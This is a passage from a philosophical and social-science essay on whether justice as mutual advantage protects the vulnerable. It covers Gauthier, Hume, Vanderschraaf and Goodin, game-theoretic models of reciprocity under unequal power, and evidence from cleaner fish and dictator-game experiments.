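Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who works in the same tradition, objects that this assumes property rights at the start, when they should result from the bargain. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson, 2022) quotes his complaint that the result is no longer purely a theory of mutual advantage. The ban on coercion also gives the weak only limited protection. The masters in the story accept it because they want willing service from people who could withdraw that service. Gauthier thought the ban had a rationale only where people could expect to cooperate. He accepted that where parties are very unequal, one may do best by coercing the other, and his theory then gives that party no reason to stop.

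In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities are "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He admits that this doesn't match what people ordinarily regard as their plain duties. Eggers points out that people are excluded when including them would leave the others worse off, and not, as is commonly thought, merely because they can't sign or speak. Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical, so a man in a coma who will recover and go back to building boats can be part of it.

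### The vulnerability objection

Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum have argued that theories of this kind leave the people who most need the protection of justice without it. The strong can usually look after themselves. If justice has any purpose, it is surely to restrain them in dealing with people who cannot. Cruise quotes Buchanan's description of what the theory would permit if there were nothing else to morality. People who contribute nothing could be used to test bullets, killed for food, or covered in bronze and displayed as statues.

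Nussbaum made the objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), mainly on behalf of disabled people and animals. She argued that the social contract tradition confuses who designs the rules with whom the rules are for. Able adults could draw up rules that also protect other people, as a parliament does. She aimed this criticism at Rawls as well as at Hume and Gauthier. Rawls did not base justice purely on self-interest, but he set aside people with severe disabilities when working out his principles.

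Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports Barry's remark that human beings could find themselves in the place of Hume's creatures if they met a species with much better technology. Zagorac takes Hume's position to imply that justice would then lapse even among human beings. That does not seem to follow, because people would still be vulnerable to one another and still gain from rules among themselves. Hume's position does imply that the other species would owe human beings no justice. Anyone who finds this unacceptable when human beings are the weaker party needs a reason to accept it when others are.

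Sugden defends Hume by replying that the weak do have a claim on the strong, but as a matter of humanity rather than justice. For Hume, a moral obligation rests on the disapproval people feel when someone fails to do a thing, and they can disapprove of cruelty as strongly as of theft. Hume took a father's duty to care for his children just as seriously as the duty to repay a debt. A duty of humanity could also be as enforceable as a contract, since the law in Hume's Britain required every parish to support its destitute through local taxes. On this view, justice and humanity differ in where the feelings behind them come from, and it does not matter much which word one uses.

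Zagorac thinks it does matter. In her reading, Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can be moved by the suffering of almost any creature, but they mostly help those close to them. Hume gives some support to her worry when he says that the Europeans in America threw off humanity along with justice. If people are likely to abandon both at once, humanity is a poor substitute for the protection that a right provides. But justice did not restrain the Europeans either. The argument from humanity answers the charge that anything may be done to the weak, but it leaves them relying on the feelings of the strong, or on a law that others choose to make for them.

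Others reply that people too weak to bargain contribute more than the theory's critics assume. Eriksson examines several versions of this argument and finds that each covers only some of these people. Someone who cannot climb stairs can work in a building with ramps, but self-interested people will pay for the ramps only if his work is worth more to them than the ramps cost. A disabled child may bring great happiness to her parents, who want others to look after her. But after they die she may have nobody who loves her, and it would be strange to call it just to let her starve for that reason.

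Perhaps people also contribute by leaving others alone. In that case almost everyone contributes something, since almost anyone could steal or hit somebody. Eriksson replies that others will reward this restraint only in proportion to the damage a person could do without it. Someone too ill to leave his bed has no such restraint to offer. And if others only leave him alone in return, he will still have nothing to eat.

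### Vanderschraaf's community

Vanderschraaf tries to answer the objection from within the theory. In *Strategic Justice* (2019) he describes a community of self-interested people who share with the helpless because third parties will punish them if they don't. Eriksson explains how the model works.

The members of the community meet in pairs over many rounds, with no fixed end, and change partners each time. In each round, chance determines who is a provider, who is an active recipient and who is inactive. A provider produces some good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and if he rejects it, the good is destroyed and neither gets anything. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so a provider who meets one can safely keep everything, at least for that round. Everyone is inactive some of the time, as people are when they are very young or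 ill, and some people are always inactive.

Now suppose everyone follows the same rule. A provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent, whether or not that person could have objected. Active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider, however generous.

A provider who gives nothing to a helpless man gains half of one good that day. Afterwards, other providers give him nothing when he is in need, and active recipients destroy what he produces. The provider therefore has good reason to share, even though the helpless man can never do anything to him.

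Most people also do better under a rule of sharing with everyone than if they shared only with those who can object, because they will be inactive themselves at some point. Vanderschraaf finds that even someone who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider gains from the rule, as long as he is inactive more than about 29% of the time.

Sugden describes a simpler version, based on the collections that British workers used to take up for a sick colleague. Here are some made-up numbers for it. There are ten workers, one of whom can never contribute. Each round one of the ten falls sick, and every other worker who can pay gives one unit, which is worth three units to the sick person. An able worker who falls sick receives eight contributions, worth 24 units. This happens in one round out of ten, so on average the scheme brings him 2.4 units a round and costs him 0.9, leaving him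 1.5 units a round better off than with no scheme.

Suppose he now refuses to contribute when the helpless worker is sick. He saves one unit but loses his good standing until he next makes a required contribution. He has a one in ten chance of being sick in the next round and losing 24 units, an expected loss of 2.4. Unless the scheme is likely to end soon, he should contribute.

But the able workers could have adopted another rule. If they had agreed to leave out the helpless worker, each would contribute in only eight rounds out of ten and would gain 1.6 units a round rather than 1.5. Eriksson makes essentially this objection to Vanderschraaf. Vanderschraaf shows that people who already have an inclusive rule may have reason to keep it, but not why self-interested people would choose it when they can tell who will never contribute and would all gain slightly more by excluding him. If they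 couldn't tell, they might have to include everyone to protect themselves, but permanent and severe disability is usually easy to recognise.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it does not guarantee their protection. The model can answer the first charge with one example of a stable community that protects them, but the second stands because a community that excludes them can be just as stable. Sugden suggests that people might include the helpless out of humanity and then find that everyone has an interest in following the rule. That seems the most plausible explanation, though it relies on humanity rather than mutual advantage to bring the helpless in.

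The model also requires that the strong be vulnerable to someone. A provider can be perfectly safe from the helpless man, but he must at some point need other people's goods or produce goods that they can spoil. Those people must also find out what he did and be willing to turn down a generous offer in order to punish him. If he never needed anything and no one could touch what he produced, he would lose nothing by being guilty. Vanderschraaf's rule would then give him no more reason to share than Hobbes gave the baron, who could live alone behind his wall, to pay his masons.

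### Weakness as a source of duty

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests are vulnerable to our choices. The more our choices affect those interests, the stronger the responsibility. He rejects the assumption that the weak must be able to offer or threaten something before the strong owe them anything. On this view, being able to harm someone without consequences is a reason to take more care.

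Goodin argues that vulnerability explains many duties that people usually trace to agreement. If a friend promises you a lift to hospital, it matters so much that he turns up because you relied on him and didn't book a taxi. Parents have duties to a baby because it depends on them, though it never agreed to anything. Goodin has also questioned whether contribution can explain the duties citizens have to each other. As Eriksson reports, Goodin pointed out that many foreigners contribute to a country's wealth through trade, while small children and some severely disabled people within its borders do not.

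In her essays on trust, Annette Baier complained that moral philosophers had taken agreements between equals as their model, although people spend much of their lives in unequal relationships they did not choose. To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them in the belief that they will not take advantage of it. Babies do this before they can bargain. Adults can make contracts only because someone cared for them as children without one, so a society based on contracts depends on care that its contracts do not explain.

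Gauthier could reply that raising children is a good investment because most of them grow up to contribute. It usually is for society, but parents bear most of the burden and may get little in return. The reply also gives nobody a reason to raise a child who will never be able to work.

Goodin's principle needs some account of which interests other people have to protect. A shopkeeper is vulnerable to a rival who cuts his prices, and a man in love is vulnerable to the woman who may turn him down, but neither the rival nor the woman has a duty to spare them. The principle also assumes that another person's interests matter in themselves, which Gauthier was trying to avoid assuming. Goodin can explain why the fisherman should feed the man who catches nothing, but he cannot show a thoroughly selfish fisherman that he would be better off doing it. The motive claim could therefore be true even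 if Goodin is right about duty.

Goodin also argues that people should reduce the kinds of dependence that are easy to exploit, so that the weak do not always have to rely on the conscience of the strong. He is especially concerned with cases where someone needs a thing that only one other person can provide, and that person is free to refuse it. Hume's creatures are in this position, because they keep their possessions only with their masters' permission. An old woman with a legal right to a pension no longer has to please a rich nephew in order to eat. If the pension office stops paying, she can take it to court, provided that the court has some power over the office.

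## How much retaliation reciprocity needs

According to Hobbes, a government has to make the punishment for breaking a covenant greater than the gain. People without a government have to punish offenders themselves, usually a little at a time in later dealings. Game theorists can calculate how much punishment is needed, which makes the motive claim precise enough to test.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

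Suppose two neighbouring farmers can each help the other get his harvest in before the rain. A farmer who helps loses 2 sacks of grain by leaving his own field, but saves his neighbour 6. If both help, each ends up 4 sacks better off than if neither does. If only one helps, he ends up 2 sacks worse off and his neighbour 6 sacks better off.

Each farmer saves 2 sacks by staying at home, whatever his neighbour does, so two selfish farmers who were going to harvest only once would both stay at home. This is the prisoner's dilemma that readers often find in Hobbes, in a version that biologists often use, according to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019).

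If the farmers will still be neighbours next year, each can respond to a refusal by refusing to help in later years, as *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) explains. Suppose each farmer helps every year until the other fails to, and then never helps again, a strategy game theorists call Grim.

Let g be what a farmer gains by staying at home once, and h what he then loses in every later year. Next year's grain matters less to him than this year's, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. He may simply be impatient, or there may be some chance that next year's harvest never happens. His later losses add up to δh + δ²h + δ³h and so on, which comes to δh/(1 − δ). Helping therefore pays if

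δh/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + h).

For these two farmers, g is 2 and h is 4. δ therefore has to be at least 1/3, which means that a one in three chance of another harvest is enough for a selfish farmer to cooperate.

Now suppose one of them buys a reaping machine. He still loses 2 sacks by helping his neighbour, but the neighbour's help saves him less. If they stop helping each other, his yearly loss h is what the neighbour's help would have saved him, minus the 2 sacks he keeps by not helping in return.

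| Sacks the neighbour's help saves him | Yearly loss if it stops (h) | Lowest δ at which he keeps helping | Further harvests he must expect, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 2.05 | 0.05 | about 0.98 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | none below 1 | no number is enough |

The weaker farmer still gains 2 sacks by cheating and loses 4 a year afterwards, so he will keep his side of the arrangement long after his neighbour has lost interest in it.

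The stronger farmer's loss can be much smaller than his gain and still restrain him, as long as he cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a yearly loss of 0.22 sacks is enough, which is a ninth of what he would gain by cheating.

That figure is probably too low in practice, because it assumes that the weaker farmer always detects cheating, that both men keep farming, and that the weaker one never forgives. The weaker farmer loses 4 sacks in each year of the quarrel, while the stronger may lose only half a sack, so the weaker has a strong reason to make peace. If he forgives after one year, the stronger has gained 2 sacks and lost less than half a sack. When punishment lasts a single year, cheating brings no net gain only if δh ≥ g, so the yearly loss must be larger than the gain. Only the top row of the table meets this condition.

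Because Grim never forgives, one accident, such as someone falling ill or mistaking the day, ends the arrangement for good. A form of reciprocity that survives mistakes needs more leverage than the formula for Grim implies.

### Withholding help and doing harm

So far the weaker farmer has only withheld help, but he could also do damage, for instance by letting his cattle into the stronger farmer's corn. The stronger farmer's yearly loss h is then the value of the missing help plus that of the lost corn, and if he is selfish, he has no reason to care how much of the loss comes from each.

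A party that nobody can hurt may therefore still have a reason to cooperate, like Hart's blacksmith, whose shell protected him from knives but not from hunger. If the stronger farmer has a fence that no cow can get through, but his neighbour's help saves him 2.5 sacks, he loses half a sack a year by cheating. At a δ of 0.9, that loss is more than enough to deter him.

Harm has to be much greater if it is the weaker party's only leverage. If the neighbour's help is worth nothing to the stronger farmer, ending the arrangement saves him 2 sacks a year, so the cattle would have to eat about 2.2 sacks a year to deter him from ending it. He would then be cooperating only to avoid the damage.

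A threat to withhold help is also usually easier to believe than a threat of harm. A man who stops helping saves himself effort, while one who raids a stronger neighbour takes a risk and may provoke something worse. Hoekstra's objection to Hobbes, that a dead victim cannot retaliate, applies only to threats of harm. Killing the neighbour removes the danger from his cattle, but it makes the loss of his help permanent.

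Withholding help is a limited form of retaliation because the stronger party can often get the same thing elsewhere. If he can replace his neighbour with a labourer from the next village who is nearly as good, he loses only the difference between them. The weaker party also benefits from being free to go elsewhere. According to *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, people cooperate more when they can choose their partners, because cooperators find one another and leave cheats to deal with other cheats. But this freedom gives leverage only to people whom others would choose.

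### The arithmetic of alliances

Hobbes thought that the weak could always deal with a strong man by joining together. Suppose a rich farmer owes one of his labourers 2 sacks of grain and is thinking of keeping them. He can easily replace the labourer, so only the threat of harm can deter him, and the most any labourer can do is steal a pocketful of grain now and then, about 0.01 of a sack a year. If δ is 0.9, one labourer's future thefts are equivalent to losing 0.09 of a sack today. Thefts by 22 labourers would amount to 1.98 sacks, just under the debt, so it takes 23 to deter him. It would take 50 if δ were 0.8, but only five if it were 0.98.

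The labourers face a dilemma much like the farmers', because each would prefer that others take the risk of stealing grain at night. If the threat works, it protects every labourer, including those who would not have gone. If there are exactly 23 labourers, the plan fails when even one can't go, but if there are 40, each can hope that the others will go.

The rich farmer can make this worse by paying the men not to steal. He would pay each man up to 0.09 of a sack, since that is what the man's thefts would cost him. If they all accept 0.05 each, he spends 1.15 sacks and keeps 0.85 of the 2 he owed.

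An alliance like this protects its members from a man who cheats them one at a time, but not from one who cheats them all at once. If he owes 2 sacks to each of the 23 and keeps them all, he gains 46 sacks and can never lose more than 2.07 to their retaliation.

The labourers can solve part of the problem because they are vulnerable to one another. If they mend each other's roofs and lend each other money, but refuse both to anyone who stayed in bed, then those who stay in bed lose far more than they gain. Hobbes's alliance can therefore restrain someone much stronger than any of its members, but it works best if the members are roughly equal to one another. They must also agree on what counts as cheating and when to act, which is hard to do in secret.

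### The folk theorem

Two farmers could both help every year, take turns, or have one help more often than the other. Game theorists have a general result, the folk theorem, about which arrangements can last. It got its name because it was common knowledge among them in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

Each player has a floor, which is the worst outcome the others can hold him to. According to the theorem, players who care enough about the future can keep up any arrangement that is physically possible and leaves each of them above his floor on average. The others can threaten to push anyone who breaks the arrangement down to his floor, and a player who cares enough about the future would lose more from that than he could gain by breaking it once.

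A farmer whose neighbour can only withhold help has a floor of 0, because he can always stay at home and tend his own field. If his neighbour's help is worth exactly 2 sacks to him, helping each other every year also leaves him at 0. He would be no worse off after a quarrel, so he has no reason to keep helping, however patient he is. If his neighbour's cattle could also eat 1 sack of his corn a year, his floor would drop to −1 and the arrangement could last. If he then fenced the cattle out, his floor would return to 0 and the arrangement could no longer last.

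In general, the harder a party is to hurt, the higher its floor (the worst outcome others can force on it) and the fewer arrangements leave it above that floor. As the floor rises, it first rules out the arrangements that give that party least, which tend to be the ones that suit the weaker party best.

Some arrangements survive, such as one in which the weaker farmer helps every year and the stronger helps every other year. The stronger man receives 2 sacks a year and spends 1 on average, which leaves him 1 sack up. The weaker spends 2 a year and receives 3 on average, so he is also 1 sack up. At a δ of 0.8, neither can gain by cheating. The weaker farmer used to make 4 sacks a year and now makes 1, but the relationship is still reciprocal. He is completely excluded from reciprocity only when he can neither help nor harm the other man at all.

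The folk theorem shows that leverage makes reciprocity possible for selfish people, but it does not predict that they will cooperate. Two farmers who never help each other are also in a stable position, since neither gains by being the only one to help.

### An experiment with unequal partners

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied how much inequality reciprocal cooperation can withstand. They argue that such cooperation works only if group members have "sufficient leverage to influence one another".

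The experimenters recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs. In every round, each player received a fixed number of tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by a number between 1 and 2 and split the result equally between the two players. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who gives one token gets 0.8 back, and the partner gets 0.8. Each player therefore does better by keeping the tokens, although equal partners both do better if both contribute. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50% chance of being followed by another.

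Hauser and colleagues prove that full contribution can last only where Grim would sustain it, which is the same condition as in the farmers' case. The values of δ below come from applying that condition to the experiment's numbers, using whichever player has more reason to cheat.

| Treatment | Tokens per round | Multipliers | Lowest δ for full contribution | Share of tokens people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
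| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| Unequal multipliers | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| Richer player has the higher multiplier | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| Richer player has the lower multiplier | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | none | 45.5% |

When one player had 75 tokens and the other had 25, with the same multiplier for both, the richer player could gain 15 tokens by keeping everything for one round. If the poorer player then stopped contributing, the richer player would lose 5 tokens in each later round. The poorer player could gain 5 tokens by keeping everything, but would lose 55 in each later round if the richer player stopped contributing. A patient rich player still had a reason to contribute everything, yet contributions fell to about half.

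The likely explanation is that people don't play Grim. Hauser and colleagues ran computer simulations in which players sometimes made mistakes, and Grim mattered little in them. Cooperation developed around a more forgiving strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift". Players using it give all their tokens if everyone gave the same share in the previous round, and give nothing otherwise. A single breach then ends cooperation for only one round, so the loss from that round has to outweigh the gain from the breach to deter it. The loss does outweigh the gain in the three treatments where people gave more than 70% of their tokens, but not in the two where they gave less than half.

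In the last treatment, the richer player would have received 72.5 tokens a round if both players had contributed everything, and 75 if neither had contributed anything, so no threat to withhold help could have induced him to give everything. Richer players still gave 39.7% of their tokens on average, and poorer players gave 62.9%. Hauser and colleagues found that in 12.4% of rounds each player gave exactly 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had and a third of what the richer player had. The richer player then received 90 tokens and the poorer 40, so both did better than they would have alone. Some of the rich players cooperated on terms that suited them, like the stronger farmer who helps every other year.

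Inequality did no damage when the richer player also had the higher multiplier. Those pairs gained the most, 55.1% over their starting tokens, compared with 43.3% under full equality. A player whose contributions earn more has less to gain by keeping them, so he can hold a larger share of the tokens before cheating becomes attractive. Under Hauser and colleagues' formula, cooperation with these multipliers is easiest when he has about 2.2 times as many tokens as his partner. Reciprocity needs a balance between what each party could gain by cheating and what it would then lose, and equal wealth is only one way to get that balance.

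Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the experiment in person with 550 people. Participants again gave about 70% of their tokens in the same three treatments, and about 55% when the richer player had the lower multiplier. The researchers also tested a game in which players earn a fixed reward only if their contributions reach a set total. In that game, players who started with unequal numbers of tokens earned less in total, even when the richer player had the higher multiplier.

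Players in that game can have good reason to reach the total even if they play only once, so a lack of leverage does not seem to be the problem. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, which reports on a similar game, suggests that unequal players disagree about what is fair. Some try to give equal amounts and others equal shares of what they have. It made little difference there whether one player had two or three times as much as the other.

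In all these experiments, players could withhold help but could not take or destroy each other's tokens. The stakes were also small, with an average bonus of $1.70 in the 2019 study. The results are therefore good evidence about the effects of dependence but provide little evidence about the effects of fear.

### Unequal power and unequal norms

The farmers and the experimental subjects kept cooperating on terms that favoured the stronger side, and bargaining theory can explain why. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash introduced a model in which two people divide something. In the simplest version, each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the total, both get what they asked for. Otherwise each gets only his disagreement point, which is what he would have without a deal. Nash argued that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains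 over their disagreement points. If they are dividing 10 coins and both would have nothing without a deal, they take 5 each. If one would have 4 coins without a deal and the other nothing, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3.

In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) modeled bargaining when such differences run between whole groups, such as professors and students dividing the work and credit for a joint paper. People in their models bargain with one another and adapt to the demands they encounter. In a population without groups, a norm of equal shares tends to emerge, since two people who both demand 60% fail to agree, and two who both demand 40% leave 20% unclaimed. If people can see which group a partner belongs to, however, one group can demand 60% from the other and the other 40%, so that their demands always add up to the whole.

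O'Connor reports in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that the group with the higher disagreement point (what it gets if bargaining fails) was more likely to end up with the larger share. The same was true of a group that had more income from elsewhere or could do better by not bargaining at all. An established professor, for example, loses little if a joint paper comes to nothing, but a student's career may depend on it.

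In an example from *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022), two people divide 10, and each can ask for 4, 5 or 6. A woman whose partners have nearly always asked for 6 should ask for 4 if she gets nothing when they fail to agree. But if she would get 4 even without an agreement, asking for 4 gains her nothing, and she may as well ask for more. Her partners then learn to ask for less. She has not threatened anyone and may not even know she has an advantage.

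Her partners may also apply the lesson to other members of her group. In one version of their model, LaCroix and O'Connor gave only a few members of a group a high disagreement point, let everyone mix for 100 rounds and then put them in permanent pairs. By the end, 90% of the powerful members demanded the larger share. 31% of the other members of their group did too, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful.

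These simple models show how a difference in power could produce a lasting norm that both sides have reason to follow, but not that this has actually happened. A 60–40 norm is still reciprocity, because each side concedes something and gains by doing so. It fits the golden rule badly, since few people who get the larger share would choose the norm if they imagined themselves getting the smaller one.

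### A threshold or a matter of degree

In the game theory, more patience (a higher δ) can offset more inequality, but only up to a cut-off. For two players from the experiment with the same multiplier of 1.6, full contribution can last when δ is at least 0.25 if each has half the tokens. If one of them has two thirds, δ must be at least 0.5, and if he has three quarters, 0.75. If he has four fifths or more, no δ below 1 is high enough, so his partner cannot get him to contribute everything by threatening to withhold tokens. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this general kind has such a cut-off, though its position depends on the game.

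The cut-off applies to one particular arrangement, and a richer player who is past it may still have reason to contribute something, so the terms get worse for the weaker party before cooperation ends. The terms probably change less than theory predicts. *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* describes a laboratory game in which players who failed to agree fought, with a random outcome. Players with a better chance of winning demanded more, but not as much more as they would have if they were only maximising their own gains.

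It is less clear whether unequal power makes a breakdown more likely. Powell (1996) points out that a weak bargainer will accept offers that a strong one would refuse, which makes a breakdown less likely, but that a strong bargainer also demands more from a weak one, which makes it more likely. In experiments by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), conflict was more likely between unequal players when they made their own demands. When the proposal came from outside, the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict.

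The motive claim is right that a selfish party needs to have something to lose, but the party that can impose the loss doesn't have to be its equal. A patient party may keep its word to a much weaker one for fear of a loss that is small compared with what it could gain by cheating. The weaker party risks getting worse terms as its leverage shrinks. If it can neither help nor harm the stronger party, a selfish partner will have no reason to offer it any terms.

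## What the strong do when the weak cannot retaliate

Real parties may be less selfish than the farmers in the game theory example, or may misjudge what they have to fear. Biologists, economists, anthropologists and historians have described cases in which the power to retaliate varies, and these cases give some idea of how far restraint depends on that power.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

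The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, which biologists call its clients. A cleaner may have more than 2,000 encounters with clients a day. Both sides usually gain, but cleaners also like the mucus that protects a client's skin, and they will bite it off if they can. A bitten client jolts visibly, so divers can estimate how often cleaners cheat by counting jolts.

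About 15% of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size. The rest graze or eat plankton and could not eat a cleaner. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report Redouan Bshary's Red Sea counts of how often clients jolted during cleaning. Clients in general jolted about 5 times per 100 seconds, while the typical predatory species did not jolt at all, whether or not it could reach other cleaners.

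Body size could explain part of this. Among harmless fish that live near a single cleaner, larger species jolt less, even though they are no more likely to punish a bite. If predators also tend to be larger, cleaners may treat them well partly because of their size.

A comparison within species avoids this problem. Some plankton-eating fish visit cleaners sometimes alone and sometimes in large schools. Alone, they jolt about 5 times per 100 seconds, like other clients, but in a school they jolt about 20 times. A lone fish can swim off to another cleaner, while one in a school usually stays as long as the others do. Bshary and Noë think this may be why cleaners bite schooling fish so much more.

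In a 2002 experiment, Bshary and Alexandra Grutter offered cleaners prawns and an anaesthetised surgeonfish, which could not leave, chase them or flinch. Most of the cleaners ignored the prawns and scraped the surgeonfish. But the surgeonfish had no parasites, so the result is better evidence of what cleaners prefer to eat than of how they would treat an unconscious client that needed cleaning.

Harmless clients that are awake have some leverage. Long-nosed parrotfish, which range over several cleaning stations, went elsewhere for their next cleaning after about 90% of bites. Fish that can reach only one station often chase a cleaner that bites them. The chase nearly always ends the encounter, so the client loses a cleaning, but the cleaner typically doesn't bite on that client's next visit. When Bshary moved cleaners to unfamiliar stations, the local fish often chased them before they had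 done anything wrong, perhaps to show that they could. Clients with other cleaners to choose from behaved normally towards the newcomers from the start.

A cleaner fish gains a meal by exploiting a grazing fish, but the grazing fish can't gain anything by exploiting the cleaner, so the two are far from roughly equal. *From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) models such one-sided relationships. In the model, cooperation survives as long as the victim has enough control over how long the encounter lasts. As the victim loses that control, the relationship turns into parasitism.

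The opposite puzzle is why predators, which are far stronger than the cleaner, usually don't swallow it after the job is done. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that a predator gains more from many future cleanings than from one small meal. Nobody had tested this when Bshary and Noë wrote, and there was some evidence that predators occasionally eat cleaners. If Trivers is right, the predator is like the stronger farmer who still needs his neighbour at harvest time.

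Cleaner fish presumably don't act from conscience, so they are a good test of what self-interest alone can produce. They cheat less when the client can kill, chase or leave them, as the motive claim predicts. People might behave differently because some of them care about what happens to the other party.

### When the receiver cannot refuse

Economists study the effect of removing a weaker party's power to retaliate by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, they both get their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse. Any difference between what people offer in the two games roughly measures how much they fear refusal.

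In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both the ultimatum game and the dictator game and found that people offered significantly less as dictators when real money was at stake. They concluded that a sense of fairness could not fully explain generous offers in the ultimatum game, though it seems to have been part of the explanation. In *Dictator game giving*, Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report that 79% of the dictators who had $10 to divide left something for the other person, and 20% left half. The most common gift was $3.

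Later experiments mostly agree. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, 64% of people gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the money. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), another meta-analysis, estimates the average offer at 42.6% in the ultimatum game and 30.6% in the dictator game. The receiver's share therefore falls by a little over a quarter when she cannot refuse the offer.

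The size of the drop seems to depend on where people live. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates that offers fell from about 42% to 36% in the least developed countries in its sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and from 38% to 21% in the most developed. The two groups are hard to compare because researchers in rich countries usually test students in laboratories, while those in poor countries more often test other people in the field. Dictators in richer countries still gave less after the analysis allowed for this, so people's readiness to share with someone powerless evidently varies between societies.

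Some dictators may give because they are afraid of what the experimenter will think, or because they hope to be invited back. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, tried to remove these motives. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator kept any ten items and sealed the rest in the envelope. A few envelopes held only blank slips from the start, so a recipient who got ten blank slips could not be sure that a dictator had kept the money. Two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and only two out of 36 gave half.

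Bolton and colleagues tested directly whether being observed by the experimenter affects giving and found no evidence that it did, which weakens the case that most giving to the powerless is concern for one's reputation. They suspect that differences in the written instructions explain why some groups of dictators give so much less than others. Hoffman and colleagues had themselves found that people gave less when the instructions described the division as a sale, or told them they had earned their role by doing well in a quiz. Even in the cardboard box, a third of people gave something to a stranger who would never know who they were.

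In the standard dictator game, the dictator can only give money or keep it. In some experiments dictators can also take money that the experimenters have given to the other person, and then they tend to give less. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann found a sizeable one when they reanalysed his data in 2014. Someone who gives $2 when the worst he can do is give nothing may think that giving nothing is decent when he could have taken the other person's money.

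Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested what they called the impunity game, which comes between the other two. The proposer chose between an equal split of $4 and one that favoured him. If the receiver turned down the unequal split, she lost her share but he kept his. By the last five rounds, every proposer was taking the larger share. In an otherwise similar game where refusal cost them both their money, only 30% of pairs ended with the proposer taking the larger share and the receiver accepting it.

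The fall from frequent fairness to none at all may partly reflect the rules, so it may support the motive claim less strongly than it appears to. Proposers played ten rounds and had to leave at least a little each time. Someone who took the larger share in every round would still have left $10 of the $40 he divided, or 25%, close to what an average dictator gives. Bolton and colleagues found in their later experiments that people decide how much to give out of the total for the whole session, so many proposers may have felt they had already given enough.

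Some people even give up the power to impose their own terms. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide whether the receiver could reject their offer. Selfish and generous proposers alike should withhold that power, since they could then divide the money exactly as they liked. Most proposers granted it anyway. Perhaps they thought it unfair to decide for somebody who had no say, a concern about power itself that neither game was designed to measure.

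### Unequal power to punish

The receiver in a dictator game has no power, but outside the laboratory weaker parties can often hurt stronger ones, though less than the stronger could hurt them. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups whose members differed in this way. Players decided how much to put into a common pot and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Strong players could spend the same amount as weak ones and cause a larger reduction.

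Unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones with the same average power to punish. Strong players contributed about as much as the others, punished more and ended up richer. An earlier version of the paper by Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players still contributed, but less, so the finding of similar contributions may depend on how one analyses the data.

The weak players could still punish the strong ones, however, and several could punish the same strong player. The experiment therefore fits the earlier calculation that much weaker partners can restrain a stronger one. It provides no evidence about what the strong players would have done if the others had been unable to punish them.

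Giving people the means to hurt each other may also make them more likely to do it. *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (Lawler, Ford and Blegen, 1988) compared two theories in bargaining experiments. Bilateral deterrence theory predicts that two equally powerful bargainers will punish each other less as their capacity to do damage grows, because each has more to fear from retaliation. Conflict spiral theory predicts that they will punish each other more, because each expects the other to attack and wants to strike first. The theories also disagree about unequal bargainers, with deterrence theory predicting that they will punish more often than equals do.

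Edward Lawler's later summaries of this research favour deterrence, which supports the motive claim, at least for people who bargain repeatedly over small sums and can survive being punished. Hobbes's people might not survive the first blow, so they have much more reason to strike first.

Abbink (2019) describes an experiment closer to that situation. Two players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. Whoever had more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the other's future earnings and any ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, which makes sense, because a player who can count a rival's weapons knows when it is safe to attack. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not always stop them from arming.

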